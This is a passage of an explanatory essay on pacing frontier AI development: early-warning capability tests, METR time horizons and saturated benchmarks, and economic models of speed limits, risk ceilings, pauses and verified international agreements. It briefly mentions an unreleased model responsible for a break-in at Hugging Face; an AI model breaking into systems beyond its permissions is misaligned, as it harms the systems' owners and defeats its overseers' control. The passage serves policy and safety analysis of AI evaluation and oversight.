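Since tests tend to detect a crossing late, a developer can set a warning line below the danger level, as Google does with its alert threshold. Under the formula from Bova and colleagues, the gap between the two must be roughly 3/*r* for the tests to have a 95% chance of detecting that a model has passed the warning line before it reaches the danger level. That gap is 1.5 units for the better tests and 6 units for the weaker ones. If the danger level is 5, the warning line for the weaker tests would have to be below the bottom of the scale.

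This assumes that ability rises smoothly and that testers can check it at every point. If each new model is instead two units above the last, the last safe model may be as much as two units below the danger level, and the tests have to trigger a warning on that model. The better tests would then need a margin of 3.5 units, so large jumps require large margins even when the tests are good.

Early-warning tests measure something that changes before the dangerous ability is complete. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, when ordinary benchmarks may not yet be informative. Partial progress is another early sign. On the 32-step practice cyberattack, newer models got further than older ones before any model completed all the steps.

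### Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

When tests leave too much doubt, some developers apply safeguards without establishing that a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same approach to biological dangers with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and to cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, treating each model as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

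OpenAI applied this reasoning to the Critical threshold in August 2026, when it paused some internal work with Astra without waiting for proof that the threshold had been crossed.

A simple calculation supports the practice. Suppose safeguards would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100 times as much as they do. They are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. In the earlier example, that chance was still 2.4% after a clean result from the better test, so the developer should apply the safeguards even though the model passed. A clean result would justify omitting the safeguards only if the test caught at least about 92% of dangerous models.

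The practice changes what a declared threshold means, because safeguards are now required once the tests stop being convincing, which may happen well below the written level. Adding filters and guarding the weights at that point is a modest burden. Stopping development is a much larger one, and it gives the developer a strong motive to find the evidence reassuring. Bova and colleagues warn that people working to a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then look for tests that justify the dismissal.

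### Time horizons and saturated tests

METR's *time horizon* is probably the best-known measure of how close AI is to doing long tasks alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve falls to 50%.

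A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour time horizon is expected to succeed about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

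| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Best public models (November 2026, on new and harder tasks) | Up to 27 hours |

The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. A steady trend is a useful warning because a developer can estimate when models will reach a given level and prepare for it.

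By early 2026, however, the tests had become *saturated*, meaning the best models could do nearly all the tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are about 13 months of progress apart. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tests had lost sensitivity at the level of the newest models, as in the right-hand columns of the detection table.

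The harder tasks in November's update restored some of the measurable range for work that a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues found that, on METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Judgment is harder to test because people have to grade the answers, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. Testing it still matters because an AI system that automated research would have to choose what to study. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

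Even where METR can check the answers automatically, the trend is more certain than any one model's position on it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress.

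Equal multiples of human time also differ in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A safety margin of two doublings, for example, would therefore give more protection in some parts of the scale than in others.

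### From test scores to real harm

Models that score well don't always do good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the organization's capability index, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded their work.

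Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism. He compared benchmark time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their own models complete. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he converted scores on a capability index into time horizons instead of using direct measurements, and because some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

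A test that exaggerates a model's real ability gives the developer an early warning, which may waste money but leaves time to prepare. Weak elicitation is worse because it understates the model's ability and delays the warning. A model that is too unreliable to meet an employer's standard may still be dangerous, since a criminal who can try repeatedly may do a great deal of harm with it.

### How much assurance tests provide

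The Frontier Model Forum argues that well-designed assessments can show that a model's risk is acceptably low. Its case is strongest for models clearly weaker than one already in safe use. For more capable models, it recommends starting with benchmarks, then testing bottlenecks, then simulating attacks, though developers may combine these methods. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

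Developers of frontier models have had to rely heavily on judgment. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, the model scored near the maximum on most of the automated tests of its ability to do research, so the company turned to a staff survey. The model would stay below the threshold if most of those surveyed thought that it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and that it made them less than three times as productive. If a quarter of them had thought it could do the job, the model would still have stayed below the threshold, although that would have been strong evidence of a problem.

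Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.5 was still probably right, since the model seemed to be a moderate step beyond earlier ones that people already had experience with. But this argument relies on continuity, so it would be much weaker for a model that made a large jump.

Outside evaluators also make judgments. METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the model's release. It found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Access to more internal information can improve such a judgment, but readers may not be able to check it, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

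### When small steps pay

Diekert's result that small steps bring no benefit depends on the planner learning nothing about how far away the threshold is. The result no longer holds if a test can reveal that the threshold is near.

The planner in the earlier example starts at a safe level of 0.2, thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and plans to go to 0.5. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the threshold lies within the next 0.1, the test never raises a false alarm, and she stops if the alarm sounds.

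| How she goes from 0.2 to 0.5 | Chance of a catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|
| One step, no test | 37.5% |
| Three equal steps, no tests | 37.5% |
| One step, with a test beforehand | 27.5% |
| Three equal steps, with a test before each | 7.5% |

The test before the single step covers only the first third of the distance. If she takes three steps, a test covers each third, so she crosses the threshold only if the test for the third that contains it fails. Even if the tests caught only half of the dangers, the risk would be about 19% with three steps, compared with 31% with one.

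Warnings also change how far it is worth going. Without tests, this planner did best to stop at 0.5. If the gains and damage stay the same and she runs the better test before every step of 0.1, she does best to continue to 0.9 unless an alarm sounds. Her total chance of catastrophe is then 17.5%, which is less than the 37.5% she accepted without tests but more than twice the risk of stopping at 0.5 with tests. Better tests can make each step safer but also lead a developer to go further, which offsets part of the reduction in risk.

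More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test gave a false alarm 10% of the time, a planner who could have reached 0.5 safely would stop too soon in 27% of cases with three tests, compared with 10% with one. She could investigate each alarm before stopping, but that takes time, and a competitor may keep going in the meantime.

The case for small steps is strongest when a danger builds up visibly, as when each new model completes a little more of an attack. It is weak when the danger depends on a single missing ability, because tests may show almost nothing until a model acquires it. Bova and colleagues also point out that competition may lead developers to make a few large jumps instead, which reveal less about how danger grows with capability. They suggest that a cautious government consider requiring developers to scale up gradually if past models turned out to be more dangerous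 than they first seemed and a stronger one is about to arrive. Testing saved versions of a model would also provide smaller steps, as long as the developer waited for the results before training further.

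## Which rules for pacing AI follow once the assumptions are relaxed

The basic stock-threshold model's advice is to advance until the next step's expected damage exceeds its gain, and then stay there for good.

That advice depends on all five of the model's assumptions. Economists, forecasters and AI companies have proposed other rules for cases where some of those assumptions fail.

| Rule | What it limits | Assumption it drops |
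|---|---|---|
| Adaptive speed limit | How far a technology may go by each date, given what people have learned | Nothing gives advance warning |
| Risk ceiling | The chance of a catastrophe in each month | The threshold is fixed |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | The resources left for making AI more capable | Capability is easy to measure |
| Pause before release | The date on which a developer deploys a finished system | Nothing gives advance warning |
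| Verified pause | What rival countries may develop | One controller decides |

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

If people can learn about a danger along the way, a planner has a reason to go slowly. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning. People learn *by doing* when they make a technology more powerful or use it more widely and observe the effects. They learn *by waiting* when they keep the technology at the same level and see what happens over time, which may reveal a delayed side effect. Learning by doing is risky because, in this model, nobody can take the technology back, but waiting delays the benefits.

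A company chooses how far to advance a technology, and a regulator sets the rules. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm or receives an outsized share of the gains. An *adaptive speed limit* caps the level the company may reach by each date. The cap can rise as evidence arrives, but it never falls. The regulator sets the cap by working out how far she would go by each date if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

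Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about the speed limit. The first is that no other rule has a better worst case for society. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately, and she may not know how much of the harm it would bear. A rule's worst case is the combination of these two unknowns that leaves society worst off under that rule. If the company goes up to the cap, it follows the regulator's plan. If it stays below, something has worried it, and since the company likes risk more than society does, society should welcome its caution.

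The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the rule she announces. Some other rules, such as certain taxes, can match the speed limit's guarantee. But at some point the regulator would do better by changing them, and a company that expected this could act to influence the change. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives her a reason to abandon it.

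An example shows why a speed limit can work better than a fixed cap. Suppose a year of full use is worth 10 to society if a technology is safe and does 20 in harm if it is dangerous. The chance that it is safe is 70%, a year of study would show whether it is, and only the next two years matter. A fixed cap of zero gives society nothing. If a fixed cap allows full use, a company that bears half of the harm expects to gain 8 from starting at once and 7 from waiting for the study. It therefore starts at once, and society's expected gain is only 2. A speed limit that allows no use in the first year, and full use in the second if the study finds the technology safe, raises society's expected gain to 7. A fixed cap can't do this because it either allows too much use in the first year or too little in the second. If nobody expected to learn anything, the speed limit would have no advantage.

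The cap sets a level for each date, so a regulator only needs to know whether a system is above or below it. The regulator doesn't need the evenly spaced scale that a cap on annual increases would require.

The guarantee protects society whatever the company knows or wants, but not if the regulator starts with badly mistaken beliefs. The model also leaves out rival companies or countries that the rule doesn't cover, and catastrophes that end everything, after which nobody would be left to learn from doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

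Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. That is a fair example of learning by doing. But if harm can take years to appear, a few years without it are weaker evidence than they seem. Koh and Sanguanmoo were also writing in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

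The "common limits" that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November resemble an adaptive speed limit, since developers could go further once they reached a safety milestone. One objection is that companies eager to continue would be judging their own milestones. OpenAI partly answers this in its proposal for a federal framework by saying that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI.

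Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the limit among Amodei's five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies.

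### Safety knowledge as a second stock

Waiting can also make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by letting a dangerous technology become safe at a rate that is lower the further people have already taken it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

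In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan turns this into a model with two stocks. One is capability. The other is safety knowledge, which includes methods for training AI to pursue the intended goals, for seeing what happens inside it and for testing it. Safety knowledge reduces both the state hazard of operating AI and the step hazard of advancing it:

*monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) / 2ⁿ*

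Here *n* is the number of times that safety knowledge has halved the hazard. Safety knowledge gained today also protects later models. But safety and capability research need the same chips, so a company that builds up one stock faster has less computing power for the other.

In this model, whether a capability level is dangerous depends on the state of safety knowledge. A level that would be disastrous with today's safety knowledge might be tolerable after five more halvings.

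### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

Gan asks whether a government can keep to both a *risk ceiling* and a *development deadline*. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in each month. The deadline sets a date by which AI must reach each level of capability, so that a foreign rival doesn't get ahead.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes, as an example, that each company be allowed to run less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

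Gan reuses his scenario for racing companies, in which the full-speed transition to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which would make a catastrophe about 94% likely within a month.

| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for three companies together | 0.049 a month |
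| Necessary reduction in the final model's hazard | 57-fold, or about 5.8 halvings |
| Time for each halving if all computing power goes to safety research | 2.9 months |
| Total time for the halvings, before rounding | 17.2 months |
| Time available | 18 months at full speed plus 12 of delay, or 30 months |
| Lowest productivity that could be enough | 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the assumed value |

If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and keeping both promises would be impossible under any rule. Even 0.57 may be too low, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the more capable AI.

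Gan then describes a plan in which the company puts all of its computing power into safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to continue the safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, whether both promises can be kept is an open question.

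At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example and derived the 8% from that and his other assumptions, so neither number is a forecast. Some forecasters and most surveyed AI researchers give much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe.

Under the plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Better evidence about safety research would reduce this loss. If the government knew the research was as productive as assumed, the company could spend 7.5 months on safety first, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

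The weakest point is the productivity figure, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a one-year pause and calculated that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. His plan also relies on early lessons applying to much stronger models. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful, safety research would have to be more productive than he assumes.

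A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months and 60% within 30. Gan's ceiling and deadline guarantee only that the total stays below about 77%. His plan does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. A government could instead cap the total risk, although it would face the same shortage of time.

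A risk cap requires someone to estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project compares its 1% cap with the American limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can support the aircraft figure with tests and records, but AI assessors would have to rely heavily on judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges these problems but still prefers a risk cap in the long run, because companies could meet it by making AI safer, for instance with designs that are easier to monitor, as well as by slowing down.

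Pacing AI would start with rules that are easier to check. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all of their computing power to serve customers. After that, they might have to reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Publication would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety work, because competitors would get the results too. Alternatively, the rules might limit companies to using AI models at least nine months old for their research.

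If safety research is less productive than assumed, a risk ceiling leads to a longer delay, whereas minimum shares of computing power lead to a higher risk. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that holds the monthly risk steady requires 12 months of delay if the research is as productive as assumed, 25 if it is half as productive and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum shares that cause a year of delay do so however productive the research is. If the research achieved nothing, they would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level.

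### When to pause

Gan finds that a one-year pause usually does the most good at the start, even though three-quarters of the hazard in his full-speed scenario comes in the last three months. The first model is not very dangerous to operate, and what people learn during an early pause protects everything that comes later. If the company moves its research computing power to safety for that year, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

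Delaying a pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. The gain is modest, since the chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Bostrom (2026) makes a stronger case for pausing late in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could end aging and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase expected lifespans even if the chance that it would kill everyone were nearly 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

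It can still be worth delaying a launch to make it safer. Someone with 40 years left to live has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in an average month. If a month of safety work would cut the risk of launching from 20% to 18%, the chance of surviving the launch would rise from 80% to 82%. This is a relative improvement of 2.5%, which outweighs the 0.2% risk of dying during the wait. If a later month would cut the risk only from 5% to 4.9%, the relative improvement would be about 0.1%, and waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

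Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. Progress might be very rapid for the first weeks or months and fairly rapid for the next year, before the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment.

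He also replaces the fixed launch date with a series of tests. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% risk fails four out of five tests on average, so repeated tests soon expose it. But a few tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. As with an adaptive speed limit, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and works on it for longer if it keeps failing.

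Many people will reject the starting point. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays can be justified when those lives count. He leaves that comparison for another paper.

His late pause also works only if the finished system is safe to keep. Most of the AI risk in his model comes at launch, while Gan counts the danger of operating a system during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the usual level of safety research starts to do more harm than good about two months before the end. The Hugging Face break-in supports Gan on this point, because the model responsible had not been released.

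Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again. Research might move to less careful developers or into secret military programs. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.

In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because progress would then be faster and the company would spend less time at the most dangerous levels. But Gan assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. If speed does add danger, Bostrom's concern could outweigh this benefit.

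On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

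Both views can be right, because a company can lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while the date when the world gets dangerous AI hardly changes, since its rivals and its own smaller experiments continue. The benefit depends more on what Anthropic does with the time. At Gan's assumed productivity, six weeks of safety research would remove about 11% of later hazard at the usual level of effort and about 28% with all computing power. These figures come from a scenario with more advanced AI, and they would apply only to Anthropic's own models unless it shared what it learned.

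In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already objected to one-off slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies. He also wanted companies to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

### Pauses between rival countries

A rule in one country may increase the danger if another country keeps racing. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind. When both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If only the leader adopts a risk ceiling, the chance rises to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end and gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous levels too. Reserving 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety slows the leader more evenly,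 and the chance falls to 41%.

This result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's argument that a slowdown is most valuable late, when the risk is highest and AI can help with safety research. The project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Gan's figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends when either country finishes. If it ends only when both finish, the chance of catastrophe is about 99% with or without the ceiling.

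If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each may fear that the other is continuing in secret. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping an agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1 for an open race or for cheating and being caught in time. With these payoffs, inspections can remove the incentive to cheat without being close to perfect. They need only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

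Inspections have to become more intensive as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later catches up sooner and leaves inspectors less time to find it.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret program needs to catch up | Payoff from the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
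| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

In Gan's model, inspections cost so much after 18.9 months that both countries would rather race. That figure depends on payoffs and costs Gan chose for illustration, but the reason for a limit does not. The AI Futures Project's international proposal, Plan A, includes a five-year pause, so its designers would need a way to extend the limit.

One way to move the limit is to make the agreement more valuable. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the limit moves to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspections helps more, moving the limit to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the agreement never starts. Two countries with equal computing power could not start an agreement at the original inspection cost, even if one were six months behind, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months.

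Very high stakes can make an agreement harder to enforce. Under the catastrophe risks in Gan's scenario, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would not resume development even after catching the follower cheating, so inspections would not deter the follower. The leader's threat to resume would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

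Anthropic has said that a global pause would need to include the leading companies and give them a credible way to prove they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he doubted the company really wanted to slow down. Reliable inspections would make its sincerity matter less. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to start preparing such inspections.
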